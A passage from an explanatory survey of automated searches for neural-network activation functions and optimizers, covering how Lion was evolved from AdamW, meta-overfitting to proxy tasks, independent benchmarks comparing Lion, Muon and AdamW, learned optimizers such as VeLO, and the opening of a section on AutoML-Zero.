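The search then moved to functions that use statistics from the whole batch of examples instead of one number at a time. These scored very well on the synthetic tasks but did badly elsewhere. The table gives the synthetic test loss, where lower is better, and the results on four standard benchmarks. CLRS-30 tests whether a network that has learned to run classical algorithms can handle larger inputs, and molhiv tests whether a network can predict which molecules inhibit HIV.

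| Function | Synthetic loss (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CLRS-30 | molhiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 93.1 | 94.7 | 73.5 | 86.2 | 75.6 |
| GELU | 78.8 | 94.8 | 74.5 | 87.4 | 75.8 |
| GELU-Sinc | 68.7 | 94.8 | 73.9 | 88.7 | 77.6 |
| GELUSine | 54.7 | 94.6 | 74.5 | 86.7 | 76.5 |
| Turbulent (uses batch statistics) | 29.8 | 88.6 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 75.5 |

Turbulent has by far the lowest synthetic loss in the table but the worst score on every benchmark, a clear case of meta-overfitting. Another function that used batch statistics had even lower synthetic losses but scored 0.1% on ImageNet, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. The researchers had to test candidates on the larger tasks to find the useful ones.

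Vitvitskyi and colleagues consider GELU-Sinc the best function overall. It scores 1.3 points higher than GELU on CLRS-30 and 1.8 higher on molhiv, but 0.6 lower on ImageNet. The table has no error bars, so it is hard to tell how much of these differences is noise. For the random baseline, they kept the form of a discovered function and drew only its constant at random. AlphaEvolve's value beat most of the draws. The researchers did not compare the search with random functions, or with asking a language model for a list of ideas and testing them all.

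Vitvitskyi and colleagues also cite a similar search by Nadimpalli and colleagues (2025), which used language models to find activation functions for classical reinforcement-learning problems. Neither search shows that its functions improve large language models, and Vitvitskyi and colleagues did not compare theirs with SwiGLU.

No searched function appears to have displaced SwiGLU, despite many alternatives. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) catalogues 400 activation functions, and researchers have proposed more gates since then. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (August 2026) lists recent designs that change the gate's range, curvature or sparsity, or let its shape adapt during training. It also proposes a gate that closes again for large positive inputs, using SwiGLU as the baseline.

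## How Lion was found by searching over programs

Lion, which Google researchers published in 2023, is the best-known optimizer to come out of an automated search. The search started from AdamW and changed its code one line at a time.

### AdamW's update

For each weight w, AdamW keeps two running averages, m of the gradient g and v of its square. At step t it computes

m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

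m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

w ← w − η·(m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λ·w)

The usual constants are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and the third line corrects this. The term λ·w, called weight decay, shrinks the weights.

Suppose the first gradient is 0.2. Then m = 0.02 and v = 0.00004, the corrected values are 0.2 and 0.04, and the ratio 0.2 / √0.04 is 1, so the weight moves by the learning rate η. A gradient of 0.002 would move it just as far, because dividing by √v̂ cancels the gradient's scale. In later steps, gradients that keep changing sign cancel out in m but not in v, so AdamW takes small steps for those weights.

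The "W" in AdamW refers to how it applies weight decay. Common implementations of its predecessor, Adam, added λ·w to the gradient, so the decay was also divided by √v̂ and weights with large gradients shrank too little. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) moved the decay out of the gradient and cut test error on image datasets by about 15% in relative terms. AdamW's main drawback is memory, since it stores two extra numbers for every weight.

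### PowerSign and AddSign

In *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017) searched for update formulas with a controller like the one Zoph and Le used for architectures. The controller wrote a formula in groups of five choices: two operands, a function to apply to each, and a way to combine the results. The operands included the gradient, its running averages and their signs. One group is enough to write Adam, with m̂ and v̂ as the operands, the identity and the square root as the functions, and division to combine the results. With up to four groups, a search covered between 10^6 and 10^11 formulas, depending on which operands and functions the researchers allowed.

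Each candidate trained a two-layer network on CIFAR-10 for five epochs, after a quick test of seven learning rates. This took less than ten minutes per candidate, and a search on 100 CPUs usually finished within a day. The researchers then ran dozens of the best formulas for 300 epochs on a much larger network.

Many of the formulas contained sign(g)·sign(m), which is +1 when the gradient and its running average point the same way and −1 when they don't. The researchers built two optimizers on it:

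PowerSign: w ← w − η·e^(sign(g)·sign(m))·g

AddSign: w ← w − η·(1 + sign(g)·sign(m))·g

If g is 0.2 and m is −0.01, their signs differ, so PowerSign shrinks the gradient to 0.074 and AddSign shrinks it to zero. If m were +0.01, PowerSign would enlarge the gradient to 0.54 and AddSign to 0.4.

Results on other tasks were mixed even in the original tests. PowerSign beat RMSProp by 0.4 points on ImageNet, although the researchers had tuned the training set-up for RMSProp, and it beat Adam by 0.5 BLEU on translation. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, the new optimizers were no better than plain gradient descent when all of them used a decaying learning rate. Adam did better on Penn Treebank, with a perplexity of 63.3 against 64.8 for PowerSign and 65.2 for AddSign, but the researchers had chosen the tuning ranges while working with Adam.

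PowerSign and AddSign did less well in a later test with more careful tuning. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced Lion, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) tuned each optimizer's learning rate and weight decay. They then trained vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and process them like tokens. On ViT-S/16, which has 22 million weights, PowerSign and AddSign both scored 77.4% on ImageNet, and AdamW scored 78.9%. On ViT-B/16, which has 87 million weights, PowerSign scored 79.0%, AddSign 78.5% and AdamW 80.1%.

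Chen and colleagues attribute the earlier search's limited results to its search space. The running averages were fixed operands, so the controller could use them but could not change how they were computed. The tiny proxy task probably also limited the results.

### Evolving whole programs

Chen and colleagues therefore searched over the whole update program, following the example of AutoML-Zero. A candidate program receives the weights, the gradients, the learning rate and two storage variables that carry over between steps. It returns the change to the weights and new values for the storage variables. AdamW uses the two variables for m and v, but a candidate can store anything in them. Because there are only two, no candidate needs more memory than AdamW.

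Each line of a program applies one of 45 common math functions (the paper's appendix counts 43) to variables or constants. The functions include the square root, the sine, the sign, and

interp(x, y, a) = (1 − a)·x + a·y

which computes a running average in one line. Without the bias correction and ε, AdamW takes nine lines. The researchers also tried loops and conditional statements but dropped them because they did not improve the results.

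With five variables and two inputs per line, this space contains about 3 × 10^27 nine-line programs, before counting different constants. Almost all of them are useless, which is why none of the two million random programs matched AdamW, even on the proxy task. From this result, programs as good as AdamW are probably rarer than one in 670,000 in the space that the random search sampled.

The main search used regularized evolution. It started with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW and sampled two programs at a time. Each mutation inserted a random line, deleted a line, or changed one input of a line, either a variable or a constant. If the mutated program was invalid, the search tried another mutation. If it did the same calculation as an earlier program, the search reused that program's score without any training.

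Since a mutation affects only one line, a larger change has to build up over several mutations that may do nothing on their own. The researchers therefore allowed lines that have no effect on the output, and these made up about 70% of a program by the end of a search.

Reusing scores saved most of the compute. The search software gives every input and function its own code number and combines these numbers in the order of the calculation. Two programs that combine the same inputs in the same way therefore get the same final code number, whatever else they contain. By the end of a search, about 89% of new programs matched an earlier one. A search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but trained only 20,000 to 30,000. *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (2023) describes the general method and notes that evolution often produces equivalent candidates.

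The proxy tasks were training a three-layer ViT on a tenth of ImageNet, with images shrunk to 64 pixels a side, and training a two-layer language model. Each took at most 20 minutes on one TPU V2 chip. One search used 100 chips for about three days. The researchers ran five searches starting from AdamW, then another round starting from the best program they had found, for a total of about 3,000 TPU-days.

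Chen and colleagues compared the evolutionary search with random search and with a version of AdamW in which only the constants evolved. Each baseline got four times as much compute. The evolutionary search clearly beat both, averaged over five runs. Its lead over AdamW must come from changes to the program's structure, since that baseline had the extra compute to find better constants. The comparison with random search is less informative about evolution itself, because evolution started from AdamW and the random programs started from nothing. Both comparisons also use the score on the proxy task, which is an unreliable guide to larger tasks.

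### Meta-overfitting

Meta-overfitting happens when a search keeps finding programs that score better on the proxy task but worse on other tasks, much as a network overfits when its accuracy keeps rising on the training examples but falls on new ones. It was a serious risk in the search for Lion because training the target models could take over 10,000 times as much compute as the proxy task.

Chen and colleagues tracked overfitting to the proxy task by testing programs on a task about 500 times larger. Scores on both tasks improved at first, but later the proxy score kept improving while the score on the larger task got worse. This began about 15% of the way through one search and about 90% of the way through another. Half of 50 searches reached this point early, and those that reached it later tended to find programs that did better on the larger task. This is one reason to run several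 searches instead of a single long one.

The researchers then chose among the promising programs by testing them on larger and larger tasks. A program that beat the baseline on a task ten times the size of the proxy was tested on a task 100 times the size, and so on. This filtered out most of the overfitted programs while the tests were still fairly small.

The proxy task also affects what kind of optimizer evolution finds. When the researchers reduced the training data, the search was more likely to find programs with stronger regularization, which limits overfitting. Shorter searches tended to produce simple variants of AdamW. One tracked squared gradients in the same way as AdaGrad, and another resembled AdaBelief, both existing hand-designed optimizers.

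### From 21 lines to six

The program that became Lion had 21 lines. Software removed nine that had no effect on the output. The researchers simplified the remaining 12 by hand:

- They deleted lines that clipped the gradient and took its arcsine, because quality did not drop without them. They also deleted a hyperbolic cosine whose result the next step overwrote.
- Three lines squared a number, took the square root, and divided the original number by the result. Since c / √(c²) is +1 or −1, they replaced all three with the sign function.
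- The program averaged the gradient into its memory twice per step, with constants of about 0.9 and 1.1. They merged the two operations into one running average.

Although the sign function was already available to the search, evolution built it indirectly, probably by altering AdamW's division by √v.

The third change shortened the program, but it also made Lion's default setting partly a human choice. The first operation computes c = 0.1·g + 0.9·m, and the second sets the new m to −0.1·g + 1.1·c, which equals 0.01·g + 0.99·m. In the evolved program, the second constant was 1.109, not 1.1, which makes the coefficient on m 0.998 instead of 0.99. A running average with constant β mostly reflects the last 1/(1 − β) steps, so rounding the constant shortened that window from about 560 steps to 100.

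### Lion's formula

The final optimizer has six lines of code, which amount to

c = β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

w ← w − η·(sign(c) + λ·w)

m ← β₂·m + (1 − β₂)·g

with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99 by default. Take the earlier example, in which the gradient is 0.2 and the momentum m is −0.01. Then c = 0.9 × (−0.01) + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.011, so the sign is positive and the weight goes down by η, leaving weight decay aside. The momentum alone is negative and would have pushed the weight up. Afterwards m becomes 0.99 × (−0.01) + 0.01 × 0.2 = −0.0079, which is still negative. A gradient can reverse the direction of a step only if it is more than nine times as large as the momentum it opposes. Lion therefore has a long memory but still reacts to a large new gradient.

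The hand-designed signSGD (2018) and its variant with momentum already used the sign of the gradient or of its running average. Lion's main novelty is its use of two different averaging rates. To test how much this matters, Chen and colleagues trained the same networks using the sign of a single running average. With a rate of 0.9 or 0.99, ViT-S/16 scored 78.2%, below both AdamW (78.9%) and Lion (79.5%).

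Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by the same amount at each step. Its steps are usually larger overall than AdamW's, so it needs a smaller learning rate. Optax, DeepMind's optimizer library, recommends a learning rate 3 to 10 times lower than AdamW's and a weight decay 3 to 10 times higher. Lion also uses less memory, because it stores one number per weight where AdamW stores two. With a batch of 4,096 images, AdamW needed at least 16 TPU V4 chips to train ViT-B/16, and Lion needed 8.

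Nobody derived Lion from a theory, but theorists have since worked out what it does. In *Lion Secretly Solves a Constrained Optimization*, a different group, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), prove that Lion minimises the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. When a weight reaches 1/λ, the decay term λ·w equals 1, which is as large as the sign term can be, so the weight can't grow any further. *Lions and Muons* (2025) shows that Lion belongs to the Frank–Wolfe family of methods, which were designed for problems with such limits. Muon, a human-designed optimizer from 2024 that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, belongs to the same family when it includes weight decay.

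### Gains that Lion's inventors reported

Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay of both AdamW and Lion. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet for networks trained from scratch, averaged over three runs. CoAtNet-3 combines convolutions with attention.

| Network | Strong augmentation? | AdamW | Lion | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 76.34% | 76.45% | 0.11 |
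| ViT-S/16 | No | 76.12% | 76.70% | 0.58 |
| ViT-S/16 | Yes | 78.89% | 79.46% | 0.57 |
| ViT-B/16 | No | 75.48% | 77.44% | 1.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | Yes | 80.12% | 80.77% | 0.65 |
| CoAtNet-3 | Yes | 84.45% | 84.87% | 0.42 |

Lion's largest gain over AdamW, 1.96 points, came on ViT-B/16 trained without augmentation. AdamW trained this network to a lower accuracy than ViT-S/16, which is a quarter of the size, so the larger network was probably overfitting. The ViT-B/16 trained with Lion had a higher training loss than the one trained with AdamW but was more accurate on new images, which suggests that Lion acts as a regularizer. Augmentation was more effective, raising AdamW's accuracy by 4.6 points, and Lion then added only 0.65.

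The batch size also favoured Lion. The researchers trained every network in the table except ResNet-50 with batches of 4,096 images. In their own tests on ViT-B/16, Lion did best at this size and AdamW did best at 256. A comparison at each optimizer's best batch size would probably show a smaller gap. With batches of about 32,000, Lion scored 77.9% and AdamW 75.4%. Lion's higher accuracy with large batches is useful for spreading training over many chips, since larger batches allow more of the work to run in parallel.

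The claim that Lion needs up to five times less compute comes from networks trained first on JFT, Google's private collection of hundreds of millions of labelled images, and then on ImageNet. On a version of the ImageNet test with corrected labels, ViT-L/16 trained with Lion for 7 epochs scored 90.43%, while the larger ViT-H/14 trained with AdamW for 14 epochs scored 90.27% and used five times the compute. On the ordinary ImageNet test, the saving was threefold. When ViT-L/16 trained for 7 epochs with each optimizer, Lion led by 0.48 points on the corrected labels and 0.63 on the ordinary ones. Again, a gain of about half a point near the accuracy ceiling corresponds to a large saving in compute.

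Lion did well on some other image tasks. In a model that matches images with text and wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 85.7% to 88.3%, two points above the previous record. An image generator trained with Lion needed 2.3 times fewer steps to reach the final quality it achieved with AdamW.

The results for language models depended on the dataset. On two public datasets, Wikipedia articles and books, Lion reached AdamW's perplexity 1.5 to 2 times faster in the medium and large models. Chen and colleagues then trained models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens from a large internal dataset and compared Lion with Adafactor, a relative of Adam that uses less memory. Perplexity didn't differ at any point in training, but the models trained with Lion scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher on average across 21 language-understanding tasks and 0.6 to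 1.0 points higher on three question-answering tasks. Both gains were smallest in the largest model. The researchers say perplexity is arguably the more reliable measure.

Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation for the other cases where Lion made little difference, such as a text-to-image model trained on a very large dataset. Large, high-quality datasets seem to narrow the gap between optimizers. This weakens the case for replacing AdamW with Lion in large language models, which train on this kind of data. They also expect no advantage from Lion with batches smaller than 64.

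Google, whose researchers developed Lion, has used it in a system that predicts clicks on search ads. Other groups have since run their own tests of it.

### What the search space left out

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search space favours optimizers similar to existing ones. The space also lacks the functions needed for advanced second-order methods, which estimate how the gradient changes and use this to rescale a whole weight matrix. Such methods need operations like matrix multiplication, but the linear algebra in the Lion search consisted of operations like norms and dot products, which treat a matrix as one long list of numbers. Muon also needs matrix operations, so no search in this space could have found it.

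A smaller evolutionary search, described in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also arrived at sign-based updates like Lion's, but combined them with Adam's scaling by past gradients. The paper presents this as independent evidence that sign-based updates work. But each candidate trained for only 500 steps, and the paper notes that the evolved optimizer's short memory may suit only short runs.

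Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTScientist*, added the missing matrix operations. Their system uses four language-model agents to propose ideas, write optimizers in a restricted language, train networks with them and review the results. If the same kind of failure keeps happening, the agents can add a small operation to the language. The resulting optimizer, RS-MR, handles only the weight matrices inside the transformer and leaves the other weights to AdamW. Li and colleagues report that it beats Muon on their own benchmark with nearly the same memory. Like the Lion team, they promoted candidates through progressively larger training runs, and they chose the final optimizer by its results in long runs because short runs can favour brittle designs.

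## Lion, learned optimizers and Muon in independent tests

Lion's inventors tuned their own AdamW baselines. Other groups have since tuned and compared both optimizers, and most also tested Muon, the hand-designed optimizer from 2024. In these tests, Lion roughly ties with AdamW at best. Muon beats AdamW on small language models, but its advantage shrinks as the models grow.

### Lion against a tuned AdamW

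In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) gave each optimizer the same computing time, either 6, 12 or 24 hours on one GPU. They trained a 120-million-weight version of BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words, and T5-Base, a small encoder-decoder transformer. They chose each optimizer's settings by a grid search on the training loss. They also made every learning-rate schedule end exactly when the time ran out, because a model reaches its best score only once the learning rate has decayed. If a new method's schedule lasts 12 hours and the baseline's lasts 24, a comparison at hour 12 measures the baseline halfway through its schedule.

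The table gives averages over three runs. GLUE tests language understanding, and SNI tests whether a model can follow written instructions. Higher scores are better on both.

| Time | BERT on GLUE, AdamW | BERT on GLUE, Lion | T5 on SNI, AdamW | T5 on SNI, Lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 77.0 | 62.0 | 34.2 | 20.8 |
| 12 hours | 77.8 | 72.0 | 38.3 | 30.7 |
| 24 hours | 77.9 | 71.4 | 39.5 | 33.7 |

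Kaddour and colleagues describe AdamW and Lion as about equal on BERT. The SuperGLUE scores after 24 hours support this, at 57.9 for AdamW and 57.2 for Lion, but the GLUE scores don't. The GLUE score of 62.0 is unreliable because its standard deviation over three runs was 13.7. On T5, the gap between the optimizers is large at every training budget but narrows as the budget grows.

Small batches may explain part of Lion's poor results. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared 11 optimizers on Llama-style models with 124 to 720 million weights, training 2,900 models in about 30,000 GPU-hours. For each model size, they tuned every optimizer on runs of about 20 tokens per weight (the Chinchilla ratio) and mostly kept those settings for longer runs.

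On the 124-million-weight model, Lion did worse than AdamW with batches of 16,000 tokens and about as well with batches of 262,000. Lion's update depends only on a sign, so a gradient that is almost pure noise still moves a weight by a full step, and larger batches average some of the noise away. Both of Kaddour's set-ups used fewer than 200,000 tokens per batch. Lion also did better with a longer warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. With 8,000 or 32,000 warm-up steps instead of 2,000, it beat AdamW on the small model. At 720 million weights it no longer beat AdamW, even with batches of a million tokens.

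Semenov and colleagues ranked AdEMAMix and MARS highest, both hand-designed relatives of AdamW. Pagliardini, a coauthor, is also an inventor of AdEMAMix, so its ranking is not fully independent.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) did the most thorough tuning, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They changed one setting at a time, kept a change if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no further change helped. They did this for models with 130, 300 and 520 million weights, each trained on one, two, four and eight times the Chinchilla amount of text. In half of these 12 cases, they retuned only the settings that had proved sensitive to scale.

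To turn a difference in loss into a difference in speed, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results,

L(D) = α·D^−B + β

where L is the final loss, D the number of training tokens, and α, B and β are constants for each model size. They then solved for the number of tokens that AdamW would need to match a rival's loss. Dividing that by the number the rival used gives the speed-up. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, and its disadvantage grew with model size. Lion's best weight decay was about 0.6, while AdamW's was about 0.1, so a test that copied AdamW's setting would have handicapped Lion.

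Wen and colleagues also explain why so many new optimizers had seemed twice as fast as AdamW. Many of the papers reporting this speedup took their AdamW baseline from the GPT-3 recipe, including its learning rate of 0.0006. On a model with about 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast.

### How Muon works

AdamW and Lion treat each weight separately, while Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts the update as a whole. A matrix stretches its input by some factor along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and these factors are called singular values. The running average of the gradient usually has a few large singular values and many tiny ones, so an ordinary step changes the layer mostly along a few directions. Muon makes the singular values of the update roughly equal.

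1. Update the momentum M, a running average of the gradient.
2. Mix some of the current gradient into M, so that the step reacts to the latest batch. (This is Nesterov momentum, and Lion does something similar.)
3. Scale the result so that no singular value exceeds 1, and call it X.
4. Replace X with a·X + X(b·XᵀX + c·(XᵀX)²), five times over.
5. Subtract η·X from the weights.

The exact version of step 4 would be M(MᵀM)^(−1/2), which has the same directions as M but sets every singular value to 1. Computing that at every step would take too long. The repeated formula, called a Newton–Schulz iteration, needs only matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly. It leaves the directions alone and changes each singular value s to

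a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵

The original code uses a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. If X has singular values of 1 and 0.01, both are about 0.70 after five rounds. The values never settle exactly at 1 because the inventors chose the constants to raise small values quickly, but training seems to tolerate the error.

Muon updates only the matrices inside the network. AdamW still updates the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, and one-dimensional parameters such as biases. Like Lion, Muon stores one number for each weight it updates.

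It is less certain why equal factors should help. Keller Jordan, who led the work on Muon, suggested that the rare directions with small singular values matter for learning and that ordinary updates neglect them. Muon also has hand-designed predecessors, such as Shampoo, a 2018 Google optimizer that multiplied gradients by matrices computed from past gradients.

Jordan introduced Muon in October 2024 as an entry in the NanoGPT speedrun, where it cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes on eight GPUs. He argued that a contest protects against weak baselines because everyone who wants the record has a reason to tune the existing method well. This is a good argument, but contestants can change the architecture along with the optimizer, and the runs are short. Semenov and colleagues found that rankings from short runs did not always hold in longer ones.

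### Muon's gain at different model sizes

In Wen and colleagues' tests on models with up to 520 million weights, Muon and three other hand-designed matrix methods were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, and no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast. With the same models, data and tuning procedure, Lion's speed ranged from 0.95 times AdamW's to slightly above it. Muon was the fastest when text was limited, but two of the other matrix methods, Soap and Kron, overtook it at eight times the Chinchilla amount of text.

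They then trained models with 1.2 billion weights. Full tuning would have taken too much compute, so they fitted a formula to the best settings at smaller sizes and extrapolated. A full search with AdamW at one text budget improved the loss by only 0.003, so the formula seems adequate. At this size Muon's speed-up fell to about 1.1, and it was no longer clearly faster than NAdamW, which is AdamW with Nesterov momentum. Across ten tests of language understanding and common sense, the Muon model averaged 67.0% and the AdamW model 67.2%. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

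The speed-ups are measured in tokens, so they leave out the extra time per step. With a careful implementation, matrix methods add less than 10% to the time per step, but that could still cancel most of a 1.1-fold gain. *OmniOpt* (2026), a later benchmark, scores run time and memory separately for this reason.

Semenov and colleagues ranked Muon below AdEMAMix and MARS, whereas Wen and colleagues ranked it above MARS. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to batch size. They used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while Semenov and colleagues' most heavily tuned runs used 131,000 or fewer. AdEMAMix and MARS average out gradient noise, which helps most when batches are small. Wen and colleagues also found that the best learning rates were two to eight times as high as those in the other study, and they tuned Muon's rate for the embeddings separately.

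The original Muon applied no weight decay to the matrices it updates, and in Semenov and colleagues' tests it fell behind as the models grew. A version with weight decay on all weights did well at every size they tried.

Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, found a larger advantage for Muon at 1.2 billion weights. They trained Llama 3-style models on the same mixture of text as Wen and colleagues, with the same AdamW settings. Muon used AdamW's base learning rate, so it got little tuning of its own. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to follow instructions. The table gives average scores on six tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

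| Text for pretraining | Pretraining optimizer | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 billion tokens | AdamW | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| 24 billion tokens | Muon | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| 193 billion tokens | AdamW | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| 193 billion tokens | Muon | 24.7 | 27.6 |

Pretraining with Muon added 1.2 to 5.7 points. The standard deviations are at most 0.6, but they cover only repeats of the fine-tuning, not chance differences between pretraining runs. Chance is a less likely explanation because the gain appears at both text budgets. The disagreement with Wen and colleagues more plausibly arises because they tested the models before any fine-tuning, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Together, the two results suggest that a small difference in pretraining loss may matter more for mathematics and code than for common sense.

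### AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers tasks other than language modelling, including image classification, speech recognition, translation, click prediction and the reconstruction of medical scans. It measures how long an entry takes to reach a fixed validation score on fixed hardware. Entrants may change the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the batch size, but not the model.

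*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first contest, which had eight tasks and 18 entries from 10 teams. One track allowed five trials per task with different settings, and the organisers repeated this five times and took the median. A version of Shampoo won that track, training about 28% faster on average than a tuned NAdamW. The other track allowed no outside tuning, and only Schedule-Free AdamW, which replaces the learning-rate schedule with a running average of the weights, beat the baseline there, by about 8%. The results include neither Lion nor Muon.

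Both appear in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026), which covers 13 entries and adds a language-modelling task. Each entry had to use a single group of settings, apart from the batch size, for all nine tasks. A score of 1 would mean the fastest time on every task. Schedule-Free AdamW came first again, although it reached the target on only six tasks. The runner-up, with 0.519, was nominally AdEMAMix but in effect a well-tuned AdamW, because it phased in AdEMAMix's extra running average over 500,000 steps and no task lasted much more than 113,000.

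AdamW variants took the first five places. Muon came sixth with 0.423 in one implementation and tenth with 0.285 in another. Better settings account for most of that difference, and faster code for the rest. Lion is listed eleventh, and the list order matches the ranks given for the other entries, so its score should be between 0.246 and 0.285.

Muon placed in the middle largely because the rules required one configuration for all tasks. The organisers ran 100 configurations of several optimizers on every task. They scored each run as the time budget divided by the time to reach the target, and estimated that time for runs that missed the target.

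| | NAdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Settings to tune | 3 | 5 |
| Best single configuration for all nine tasks | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Best configuration for each task | 1.51 | 1.97 |

With tuning for each task, Muon is about 31% faster, close to the gain Wen and colleagues measured on small language models. With one shared configuration, it is about 6% slower. Picking the best of 100 runs probably inflates both figures in the last row, but the pattern still gives engineers who can't run a search a reason to stay with AdamW. Muon also moved from sixth place to first when the organisers made every target 12% easier, which suggests it often came close to the original targets without reaching them.

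Evidence from other fields also favours Muon. The 2026 report cites a test on 17 tabular datasets in which Muon was the most consistent top performer. It also cites a test on diffusion models, the type of network behind most image generators, in which Muon and Soap reached much lower losses than AdamW.

### Optimizers that are neural networks

The search that produced Lion returned a short formula, whereas a learned optimizer is a neural network that receives the gradients and outputs the changes to the weights. The largest attempt is VeLO, which Luke Metz and colleagues at Google published in 2022. For every weight, a tiny network takes in the gradient and its running averages and outputs an update. For every weight matrix, a larger recurrent network takes in summary statistics, such as the size of the gradients and how much of the run remains, and sets the weights of the tiny networks.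 VeLO can therefore behave differently in different layers and stages of training, and the user doesn't have to choose a learning rate.

Google trained VeLO's weights with an evolutionary method. The method made small random changes to the weights, trained many small networks with each changed version, and moved VeLO's weights toward the versions that gave lower final losses. This took about 4,000 TPU-months over thousands of varied tasks, roughly 40 times the chip-days of the search for Lion, ignoring differences between chips.

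On the inventors' benchmark of 83 small tasks, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on every task, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. The inventors reported worse results outside the range of its training, on models with more than about 500 million weights, on runs longer than about 200,000 steps and on reinforcement learning. Large language models have far more than 500 million weights.

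Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO on the AlgoPerf tasks in 2023, and the results contradicted the main claims for it. VeLO did not reduce the training loss faster than competing optimizers, and its final models were not reliably better. It also requires the user to supply the planned number of steps, a setting that needs tuning for each problem.

VeLO's successors have mostly tried to get similar results with far less compute. μLO, from 2024, uses rules from theory to scale its updates with a network's width, so that an optimizer trained on narrow networks also works on wide ones. Training it took about 100 GPU-hours, and training Celo, from 2025, took 24. Celo's inventors report that it outperforms tuned standard optimizers on tasks unlike those it trained on. VeLO's inventors made a similar claim, and none of the 13 entries in the 2026 AlgoPerf results is a learned optimizer.

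### Optimizers in use

AdamW remains the usual choice for language models. Zhao and colleagues call it the de facto standard, and Wen and colleagues note that few of its challengers have been used in real pretraining runs. They name one exception, Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025. Its optimizer, MuonClip, is Muon with an added rule that shrinks the query and key matrices when attention scores grow too large. Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, used Muon the same year for GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion weights.

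These models are hundreds of times larger than any in the independent tests, and their use of Muon seems at odds with the prediction that its advantage disappears at 7 billion weights. Two companies with a lot of money at stake judged it worth using. But Moonshot, which claimed a twofold speed-up in an earlier paper, tested only the Chinchilla amount of text, the condition in which Wen and colleagues found Muon strongest. Neither company has published a full-size AdamW run for comparison, so the size of the gain at that scale is unknown.

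Muon's advantage is smaller after pretraining. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned six open Llama and Qwen models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, Muon had the higher average on five. For the Qwen models, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the two optimizers performed similarly.

There is little evidence of Lion in production. Google uses it for search ads, but Google also developed it. The clearest example from another company is MPT-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights that the American start-up MosaicML trained on a trillion tokens and released in 2023. MosaicML said it chose Lion because its updates keep a stable size and it halves the optimizer's memory. The run shows that Lion can train a model of that size without trouble, but MosaicML did not publish a matching AdamW run, so outsiders cannot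 tell whether Lion made the model better or cheaper to train.

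## AutoML-Zero and learning rules evolved from scratch

The searches for architectures, activation functions and optimizers each changed one part of a learning system and kept the rest as people had designed it. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), from a team at Google, then tried to search for the whole system at once, evolving complete learning algorithms out of school-level mathematics, starting from empty programs. Esteban Real had also led the work on AmoebaNet, and the search for Lion later applied the AutoML-Zero approach to optimizers alone.

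### Programs made of three functions

Every candidate has three functions that share a small memory of numbers, vectors and matrices, all zero at the start.

- Setup runs once and can fill in starting values.
- Predict reads one example and writes a number to a fixed place in memory, which counts as the program's prediction.
- Learn also sees the correct label and can change anything in memory.

Training alternates Predict and Learn, one example at a time. Validation runs only Predict, on new examples.

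Each line of code applies one of 65 operations. The researchers chose these from the math a school curriculum might cover before calculus, namely arithmetic, trigonometry, linear algebra and some statistics. The list has no derivatives, so evolution has to build any gradient it uses. Nothing in memory is labeled as a weight or a learning rate.

The search used regularized evolution. A mutation adds or removes a line, replaces a whole function with random lines, or changes one input of a line. The main tasks were to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs after a random matrix compressed each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. These tasks were so small that one processor core could evaluate 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second. According to Real and colleagues, a single experiment evaluated a trillion programs.

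### Evolution against random search

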